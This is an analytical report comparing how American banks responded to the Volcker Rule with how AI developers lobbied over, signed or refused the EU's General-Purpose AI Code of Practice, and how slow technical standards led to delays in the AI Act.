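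Two different methods therefore link meetings to some kind of success. The evidence on written comments is weaker and conflicting. Carpenter and colleagues mention a 2020 study of thousands of letters to the SEC that found no relation between a commenter's resources and its ability to obtain changes. A firm probably has more influence on a rule if it talks to the drafters early than if it writes a long letter about the draft.

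### What regulators expected in the meantime

The statute set a start date for the Volcker Rule. *Volcker Rule comments* (Silver, 2012), an article in Fortune, pointed out that the ban would take effect in July 2012 even if the agencies were still writing the rules. A two-year transition period would follow. For a few months, banks knew when the ban would start but not exactly what it covered or what they had to do during the transition.

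In April 2012 the Federal Reserve issued a policy statement confirming that banks had until July 2014 to comply with the statute. It told them to plan for this in good faith. They had to work out which of their activities the statute covered and how they would end or change them, but they did not have to stop trading at once. When the final rule came out, the Federal Reserve extended the deadline by a year. According to Falato and colleagues, regulators expected best efforts rather than full compliance until July 2015.

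This approach made it hard for a bank to do nothing, because a supervisor could ask to see its plan. It also spared banks from rebuilding their operations around a guess about the final rule. A bank could safely close a desk that openly traded for the bank's own profit, since any plausible version of the rule would forbid such trading. It could leave harder cases, such as large stocks of bonds that might be held for customers, until regulators published the definitions. This is the robust route from the earlier worked example.

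The final rule did not settle everything either. Two years after its approval, Americans for Financial Reform (2015), one of the groups behind the form letter, complained that it listed measures of trading activity without setting the level that would count as a breach. The rule also had no procedure for penalising banks that failed to comply. Much therefore still depended on what each bank's supervisors would accept.

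### Smaller trading books without lower risk

Several large banks announced long before the deadline that they had closed proprietary trading desks and sold stakes in hedge funds. Goldman Sachs was doing this by May 2012, nineteen months before the final rule. In *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, Keppo and Korte tested whether the banks' accounts matched these announcements and whether the banks had become safer.

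The study used quarterly data from 2004 to 2013 on all American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. It compared banks that had traditionally had large trading books and large investments outside banking, which had the most to lose from the Volcker Rule, with other banks, which had little to change. If the rule mattered, the first group should have changed more. Simply comparing the years before and after the Act would have revealed little, because every bank went through the same crisis and recovery.

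The exposed banks cut their trading books, relative to their total assets, by 2.34% more than the others. Hedge funds, which also trade but did not face the ban, showed no similar decline. In a summary of an early version of the study on the economic research website VoxEU, Keppo and Korte report that hedge funds' assets even grew. So the banks were probably not just joining a general retreat from trading. But the comparison cannot rule out the effect of other new bank regulations, such as the stricter international capital requirements of those years, which also affected the biggest traders.

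The risk of the exposed banks did not fall any further than that of the others. One measure of risk was the z-score, which conference slides by Chung, Korte and colleagues (2015), also titled *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, define as:

z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ volatility of the return on assets

A bank's z-score is the number of standard deviations its return on assets would have to fall below normal to wipe out its capital. A bank that normally earns 1% on its assets, with capital equal to 9% of assets and a standard deviation of returns of 2 percentage points, has a z-score of 5. Scores improved across the industry after 2010, but the exposed banks' scores improved no more than those of other banks, and if anything slightly less.

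A bank can shrink its trading and keep the same total risk, because that risk also depends on how closely the profits of its businesses move together. Suppose that a bank's loan profits typically vary by 10 and its trading profits by 6, and that the two are unrelated. Its total profit then varies by √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7. If the bank halves its trading and the two stay unrelated, trading profits vary by 3 and total profit by about 10.4, so the bank is safer.

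But some of the bank's trades may have been hedges, which make money when loans go bad. If it drops these and keeps trades that do well when its loans do well, its trading and lending results start to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.45 between them, the total risk is √(10² + 3² + 2 × 0.45 × 10 × 3), or 11.7, the same as before, even though the trading book is half its old size.

Keppo and Korte found signs of this. At the most exposed banks, the correlation between trading and banking profits rose significantly after the Act, while across banks in general it fell. They conclude in the published paper that these banks made the returns on their assets riskier to keep their overall risk at the level they wanted. They also report some evidence that the banks took more risk in trading and hedged their ordinary banking business less. The banks need not have acted in bad faith, since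 the Volcker Rule restricted one way of taking risk without reducing their appetite for it, which gave them a reason to look for risk elsewhere.

### Trading risk after the final rule

Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a more favourable result with better data on trading itself. They used confidential records of daily trading profits and losses from January 2013 to June 2017 at 13 banks, which together held about 90% of the industry's trading assets. They added these up by week and estimated how strongly each bank's profits responded to movements in share prices, interest rates, credit, currencies and commodities. A bank whose trading profits rise whenever the stock market rises is betting on the stock market, regardless of how it labels the trading desk.

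Before the final rule, the banks had large bets on the stock market. Afterwards, their trading profits no longer moved with it. Their exposure fell by an estimated $13 billion at most, about a quarter of the capital they had to hold against trading risk. Banks did not clearly cut other kinds of exposure, and their sensitivity to credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay, stayed about the same.

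The final rule also required banks with large trading operations to report detailed figures to regulators, including profits, losses and sensitivity to market movements. Reporting began in June 2014 for the largest of these banks and in April and December 2016 for two groups of smaller ones. Falato and colleagues could therefore compare banks that had started reporting with banks that had not. They estimate that reporting alone accounted for between half and two-thirds of the fall in stock-market exposure. Banks that did not have to report showed no decline in exposure around June 2014.

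Reporting also seems to have shifted some risk into currencies. Banks that began to report became more exposed to movements in the dollar, and the Volcker Rule exempts some currency trading. Keppo and Korte described a larger shift of this kind. Here, the increase in currency exposure was much smaller than the drop in stock-market exposure.

The two studies barely overlap in time, which may explain why they appear to disagree about whether the Volcker Rule worked. Keppo and Korte's data end in 2013, when banks had the statute and a draft rule. Falato and colleagues' data begin that year, so almost all of their evidence of improvement comes from after the final rule. Their data from before the final rule support the earlier study. In 2013, well after the big banks had announced the closure of their proprietary desks, trading profits still rose and fell with the stock market, on bond desks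 as well as share desks. It seems that banks first gave up the activity that outsiders could most easily identify, and reduced the underlying bets once they had a final rule and had to report on them.

The studies also measured different things. Keppo and Korte asked whether a whole bank had become less likely to fail, while Falato and colleagues looked for particular bets within a bank's trading. A bank can give up its bets on shares and make riskier loans. A later paper, *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd Frank Act* (2023), found that complex banks affected by the Act increased their credit risk, possibly because they made worse loans and monitored them less closely.

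On the other hand, Falato and colleagues report that two standard measures of the risk banks pose to the financial system also fell after the final rule. This makes it less likely that banks just moved all of the risk elsewhere, though other reforms of the period may have contributed. The evidence that the final rule reduced banks' bets on the stock market is strong, but it is less certain that the rule made banks safer overall.

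### How far AI developers resemble banks

Banks' response to the Volcker Rule suggests that AI developers will first change what outsiders can see. A developer could withdraw a product named in a draft rule, or publish a safety framework, and keep taking the same risks with its next model. The research on meetings probably applies to AI developers too, because people who draft AI rules also have to make their main choices early and need technical knowledge that companies have. Developers therefore have a reason to seek out the drafters of a text like the EU's Code before the first version appears.

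AI regulators would find the good-faith guidance harder to copy. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks, so they could ask about a bank's plans and check the answers against what its traders were doing. AI regulators have no comparable presence inside developers. Until August 2026, the AI Office could not demand information from a provider, so it mostly had to trust a developer's promise to prepare in good faith.

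Researchers would also struggle to repeat these studies on AI companies. Keppo and Korte could compare banks because all of them filed the same quarterly accounts, and Falato and colleagues could add up gains and losses in dollars. AI developers publish test results, but they choose many of the tests themselves, and there is no common unit for measuring the risk that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack. Even Libgober's share-price method would miss much of the industry, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares while experts were drafting the Code. One rule about AI models might also barely move the share price of a company as large as Google's parent.

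Much of the improvement that Falato and colleagues found came from making banks report their exposure. Regulators could require this because banks already knew how to calculate it. An AI regulator can require reports too, but until developers measure risk in comparable ways, the regulator will struggle to tell a safer company from one that has only changed its paperwork.

Complying early was also easier for banks than it will be for many AI developers, because a bank can sell a portfolio within weeks and buy it back if the final rule is milder than it feared. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

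## How AI developers shaped and signed the EU Code of Practice

AI developers had more freedom with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice than American banks had with the Volcker Rule. The banks could lobby over the rule but had to obey whatever the agencies finally wrote, whereas nobody could make the developers sign the Code. The Commission wanted the developers' signatures, and they knew this while they were commenting on the drafts.

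### How the experts wrote the Code

The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the most advanced models: how to assess their systemic risks, how to reduce those risks by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage them. About 1,000 participants could give feedback, according to Euronews (2025).

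The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, had little detail and included many open questions for the participants. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December, with 21 commitments and numerical targets. For example, a company would have to define an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks it had identified. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 18 commitments and no numerical targets.

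Participants had until 28 November to comment on the first draft, until 15 January on the second (a period that included Christmas), and until 30 March on the third. Even so, the chairs received 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second.

Under the AI Act, the Code should have been ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the final version on 10 July. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) blames the delay on several stakeholders who pushed back against the text. COMMUNIA campaigns for users' rights in copyright and took part in the drafting.

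Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The fullest account of these is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German organisation LobbyControl in April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics, and they relied partly on anonymous interviews, so the report presents one side's case. But it also draws on confidential lobbying papers.

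According to the investigation, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up almost half of those invited to the provider workshops. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops and instead attended crowded online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Campaigners got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. A participant from Article 19, a human rights group, said they then heard that only minor changes were still possible.

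In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Developers were indeed outnumbered, since a little over thirty of the nearly 400 organisations were model providers. But the campaigners were complaining about access to the drafters, which seems to have mattered more than numbers in American banking regulation.

The workshops also had a practical rationale, since developers know how they test their models and would have to carry out whatever the experts wrote. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the inclusiveness of the process but found that the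 speed of the drafting and the technical knowledge it required kept people out.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three firms in the consortium had ties to model providers. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while working on the Code. The consultants organised meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. An expert on public ethics told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who examines complaints about EU institutions.

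### The threat not to sign

Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. These threats carried weight because few companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had assumed there would be only about 5 to 15. If three or four of the largest had refused, the Code would have missed much of the risk it was meant to address. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big companies' signatures.

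Refusing to sign is also costly, because the developer must still show by its own methods that it complies with the Act. Suppose this would cost a developer 12 units of money, including the extra legal risk. It should then sign any Code that costs it less than 12. But the drafters don't know that figure. If the developer convinces them that it will refuse any Code that costs it more than 9, they may soften a text that would have cost it 11 so that it costs only 9. The developer then saves 2, even though it would have signed the original text. Developers that are bluffing therefore make much the same threats as those that are serious. Google and Meta both made threats during the drafting, and Google eventually signed while Meta did not.

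As a fallback, the Act allowed the Commission to set common rules itself through an implementing act if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. But the Commission would have had to write binding rules quickly and over the American government's opposition. The US Mission to the EU had already sent it a letter criticising the Code. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the draft, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

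Campaign groups could threaten to leave too, and Reporters Without Borders did leave. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, though they worried that their presence would make the process look more legitimate than it was. Their departure could embarrass the Commission but would not reduce the number of signatories.

### Two provisions from the first draft to the final text

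Comparing the drafts shows what developers had to gain. Two provisions that large companies opposed changed considerably between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Text | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Datasets obtained from others |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six risks that signatories must treat as systemic | Reasonable copyright checks before a contract |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five such risks, with a more detailed definition | Assurances from the supplier, or an analysis of samples |
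| Third draft, March 2025 | Listed only "for potential consideration" | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the data collector respected one kind of opt-out |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, but part of a wider category to consider | No commitment |

The second draft gave the example of a model that leads many organisations to discriminate illegally against large numbers of people when they use it for important automated decisions. The experts had already narrowed the discrimination provision by excluding intentional misuse. In the third draft, they moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks, along with threats to privacy and images of child sexual abuse. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a company would have to address a risk in the appendix only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced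 capabilities.

The chairs explained that they had limited the main list to risks specific to those capabilities. They called some of the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the GDPR, dealt with them better. This reasoning has some basis in the Act, which defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination, for example, does not depend on an advanced model, since even a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate.

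The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, read the same law differently. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) notes that the definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The disagreement is over whether "specific" covers only dangers advanced models create, or also older harms they can spread much further. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, protested that the draft had made protections for fundamental rights and for children voluntary.

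The protests may have had a modest effect. The final text requires every signatory to assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must base this list on broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

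Developers collect some training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, and get the rest from others. The first draft would have committed them to reasonable copyright checks before contracting for a dataset. It also encouraged them to ask how the supplier had respected rights holders' opt-outs.

The second draft went further, requiring a developer to seek assurances about a private dataset's copyright status and whether the supplier had obtained the material lawfully. The developer would then have to make reasonable efforts to judge whether those assurances were plausible. Where it lacked sufficient assurances, as with many public datasets, it would have to examine the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents, though not every work.

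The third draft required far less. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI code*, a developer now had to make reasonable efforts to find out only whether the crawlers behind a dataset had respected the Robot Exclusion Protocol. Websites use this protocol, through a file called robots.txt, to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. This check would have revealed little about the worst sources, because a collection of pirated books can infringe copyright even if the crawler followed the protocol. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books that it says Meta used to train its Llama 3 model.

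The experts then removed the measure altogether and, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code*, did not replace it. Signatories still need the copyright policy that the AI Act requires, but the Code no longer sets out how they should check data they get from others.

### Whether lobbying caused the changes

Google and Microsoft both gave EU governments confidential papers asking for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the next draft made it one. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the two competitors had made this request in identical wording, and concluded that they had coordinated their positions in detail. That is likely, although both could also have copied the passage from a trade association or a shared adviser.

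The identical wording is good evidence of how the companies lobbied, but it does not prove that they succeeded. The match is between two lobbying papers, whereas the Dodd-Frank research compared comments with the final rule. The chairs also gave a legal reason for the change, which they may have taken from the companies, heard from several sides, or reached themselves. A researcher would need to know who asked for what and when to distinguish these possibilities, but the investigators' sources said that other participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops.

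The dataset measure is even harder to attribute. Google and Microsoft had complained that the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof. But according to COMMUNIA, the chair told the last plenary meeting that the experts might drop the dataset checks because all categories of stakeholders had criticised them. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had itself asked for a narrower rule that would exempt datasets under free licences unless a developer had negotiated an individual contract for them. Rights holders presumably had different complaints, but the measure was easy to delete because no group defended it.

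Developers and campaigners sometimes wanted the same change. The first draft encouraged developers to make their business customers promise to prevent outputs that closely resembled protected works. Representatives of both groups opposed this at a working-group meeting, saying it went beyond the AI Act, and COMMUNIA feared it would lead to filters that blocked lawful uses such as parody. The experts removed it from the second draft, a change that would look like a victory for the industry to anyone who had read only the companies' letters.

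Other changes went against the developers. At the request of several participants, the third draft tripled how long developers must keep records of serious incidents, from 12 to 36 months. The copyright chapter also became firmer in places after March. Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* notes that the experts replaced promises of "best efforts" with unqualified commitments, and Slaughter and May thought that many of the last changes favoured rights holders. For example, signatories must now obey other widely adopted opt-out signals as well as robots.txt, although the chair had earlier insisted that the Code could ask only for best efforts on the other signals.

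Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings before these late changes, and it overstated at least one of the earlier ones. The third draft still required developers to prohibit copyright-infringing uses of a model in their terms and conditions, with an exception for open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that this ban had become a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output, but that weaker wording replaced a different measure, about models that reproduce their training material too closely.

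However, the groups were right about the general direction of the third draft. Besides the two provisions in the table, it weakened the commitment to publish a summary of the company's copyright policy, only encouraging companies to do so. COMMUNIA notes that the final text kept this change.

The last months of drafting are the hardest to judge because the experts finished the Code in private. Shortly before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access during this period. The firmer copyright wording suggests that these companies did not get everything they wanted, but it cannot show what the safety chapter would have contained without them.

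The chairs acknowledged that feedback had led to "substantial changes" and explained many of them draft by draft. In their final statement, they mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also stressed that the AI Office had selected them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. But an expert with no stake in a company can still soften a measure because the company might otherwise refuse to sign, and may think this is the responsible thing to do.

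### Whether the draft asked too much

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft also argued that it went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation. Part of this complaint can be tested by checking what developers already do, because they can hardly claim that a practice is unworkable if many of them follow it.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared each measure in the safety section of the code's third draft with commitments and practices described in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. These documents included safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they assess and limit severe risks, and the reports they publish with new models. The paper found relevant passages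 from at least five companies for most of the measures.

This makes it hard to argue that the safety measures were unfamiliar to the industry, though they may still have been a burden. A relevant passage can describe a milder version of a measure, and a company may not do everything it promises in its documents. The companies with a relevant passage can also vary from one measure to the next, so the result does not mean that any one of the five already did most of what was in the draft. Signing the Code also makes it harder for a developer to drop a voluntary practice when a competitor does. Stelling and colleagues say that their comparison is not a test of legal compliance.

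Their comparison also cannot show whether the draft went beyond the Act, because a practice can be common without being legally required. The chairs narrowed at least one measure for this reason. The second draft committed developers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed. The third draft committed them to do so only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The chairs acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, but said the narrower version fitted the Act better.

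The companies seem to have resisted most on copyright, which Stelling and colleagues did not cover. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called the copyright chapter "make or break" in a paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. A participant from a non-profit told the investigators that the industry's objections to outside safety evaluations were nothing compared with its objections on copyright.

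### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, the Commission confirmed that providers could use the Code to show compliance, a day before the duties of general-purpose providers began to apply. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. Several small companies had left the list and a few others had joined, including the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. All the large signatories, including Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI, were still on it.

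The signatories' public explanations differed. Anthropic said the Code advanced principles it had long supported. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, sounded more reluctant. He said the company would sign but still feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe. Such statements are weak evidence of why the companies signed, because a company that signs mainly to avoid trouble with its regulator has little reason to say so.

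xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets its duties on copyright and transparency. Because the Commission accepted signatures for single chapters, a developer could choose the part closest to its own views and leave the rest.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had made much the same objections to the second draft, so the later changes had evidently not been enough. Apple, which was also invited to the provider workshops, is not listed as a signatory either.

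No large Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all absent, although the AI Act applies to any of them that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. They may have less to gain from signing, because many of their models are free to download and the Act's open-source exemption may already spare some of these companies the duties that the transparency chapter covers. A company with few staff or assets in Europe may also worry less about a European fine. Their absence from the list does not show that they ignore the law.

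### What signatories received

The Commission could attract signatures by softening the text or by rewarding signatories. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. In the earlier example, such rewards make refusing to sign relatively worse for the developer. If its loss from refusing rises from 12 to 14, it should accept a stricter Code than before.

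The Commission also promised to be patient with signatories that fell short of their commitments. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and support them instead of penalising them. The law firm thought this could create a two-tier system. The Commission gave up little by making this promise in the first year, when it could not yet fine model providers, but a cautious company could now sign without fearing that an early mistake would count as a broken promise.

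Signing also gave companies a continuing say in how the Commission applies the Code. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and that it first met at the end of January 2026. The taskforce coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. Much of the Code depends on phrases such as "state of the art", so companies that help settle what these phrases mean can influence what the Code requires without changing its text.

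The AI Office has reason to welcome this help. In their final statement, the chairs warned that the office had too few people and that no one there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. Until the office has enough experts of its own, it will rely heavily on what developers tell it.

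### The code on AI-generated content

The Commission also used this method for the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content, and far more organisations signed. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, just before the duty began to apply.

The two totals do not fairly measure how popular each code is. Many more organisations could sign the content code, because it is also meant for those that only use generative AI, while few companies develop general-purpose models. Labelling an image is also a much smaller commitment than assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

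Public accounts of the lobbying over the content code give less detail about who asked for which changes than accounts of the campaign over the general-purpose Code. A single company probably had less power to threaten the drafters with a refusal to sign, since one refusal matters less among 190 signatories than among the 5 to 15 developers that the safety chapter was written for. The largest AI companies could still have had considerable influence, because other businesses depend on their models to mark content in a form that software can detect.

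## Unfinished technical standards and the campaign for later deadlines

The Code appeared about two months late, but the duties it explains still began on schedule. The technical standards for high-risk systems have fallen much further behind, and lawmakers postponed the duties for those systems. Companies had asked for this delay, and some of them send employees to the committee that writes the standards.

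### How a European standard is made

Work on the standards began before the AI Act was law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, to write standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The members of both organisations are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

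Someone who wants to help write a standard joins through a national body, which may charge a membership fee. JTC 21 has five working groups, where experts speak for themselves and their employers and try to agree on a draft. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote. They normally vote again on the final text before CEN and CENELEC publish it.

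Before listing a published standard in the Official Journal, the European Commission checks whether it covers what the law requires. The Commission told the European Ombudswoman in February 2026 that its reviewers look, for instance, for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work, but they cannot vote and do not draft. Parliament or a member state can still object after the listing.

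Europe has made product standards this way since the 1980s, mostly for health and safety. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, an investigation of JTC 21, points out that the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights as well. Laboratories can measure how fast a toy burns, but there is no agreed test for how much bias is acceptable in software that ranks job applicants, and the Act does not give a figure. Standards bodies often avoid such problems by prescribing a procedure instead of a result. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the investigators that this tends to make an outcome harder to enforce.

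### One standard out of the set

The original deadline for the standards was April 2025. Slides from the Council of the European Union show that the Commission then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when the duties for uses such as hiring were due to start. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, the Commission would have had no time to review the standards and companies would have had no time to apply them.

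In October 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work took emergency measures. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, the board allowed drafts that passed the public enquiry to skip the second vote. It also asked JTC 21 to have small groups of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. Some experts in the working groups objected. CEN and CENELEC called the step exceptional and temporary in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft skipped the vote, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so companies may have to follow a text with known faults until then.

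CEN and CENELEC have since completed one standard, EN 18286, on quality management. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its importance in declaring that "This standard changes everything". The standard helps a provider organise and document its work, but a provider also needs to know how to test a system for bias or how much it must log.

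*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists standards that were still in draft in July 2026. They cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (the check a system must pass before sale).

The logging standard shows how tight the new calendar is. It went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, the logging standard would take legal effect around the end of August 2027. The developer of a hiring tool would then have three months, less any delay, before its duties begin on 2 December.

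### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched for people who mentioned the committee online, mostly on LinkedIn, and found 143.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
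| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person there. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google had at least one.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says the full list had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, the business share could range from 39%, if none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, to about two-thirds, if all of them did. People who advertise their committee work online may also differ from those who don't, since a consultant has more reason than a civil servant to mention it.

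In the same reply, the Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and added that civil society was better represented than in other product safety work. A year later, however, it told the Ombudswoman that, according to a questionnaire begun in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Membership may have changed in between. But the Commission gave no response rate, and some of the independents may be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted on the business side.

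In a committee that works by consensus, several people making the same point can look like broad agreement. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who supported the same view and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend each other's comments on behalf of one company.

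Large companies also bring existing text to the drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that drafting often starts from a blank page, so a company with an internal policy can offer it as the starting point.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho questioned the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

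The Commission replied that a draft is not part of EU law until it is listed. It also rejected applying the rules for its expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude all companies that provide AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge with them.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. Her finding covers only the Commission's supervision, because she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. It does not settle whether a few companies dominate the drafting.

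### From late standards to a later law

By mid-2025 the first deadline for the standards had passed, and companies began to argue that they could not prepare for rules that did not exist. In June, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, called for a pause in applying the Act. On 3 July the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the model developer Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The heads of Siemens and SAP went further that month and called for a revision of the Act itself.

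A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the day after the letter, but the Commission's position had changed by the autumn. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had become a reference point in Brussels, said the EU should pause the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025.

Parliament and the Council supported the delay early on and spent more of their time on other matters. Talks broke down at the end of April 2026 over how the Act should treat AI in machinery and other regulated products, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), lawmakers accepted the companies' main argument and called the burden of compliance "heavier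 than expected".

In their July letter, the companies asked for a two-year delay for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Lawmakers delayed the rules for high-risk systems by only 12 or 16 months, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 as planned. The Code came out a week after the letter, so companies could no longer argue that model developers had nothing to follow. Those duties also stayed on schedule because the EU could hardly have amended the Act in the four weeks between the letter and 2 August. Mistral had asked for the delay but agreed to sign the Code the same month.

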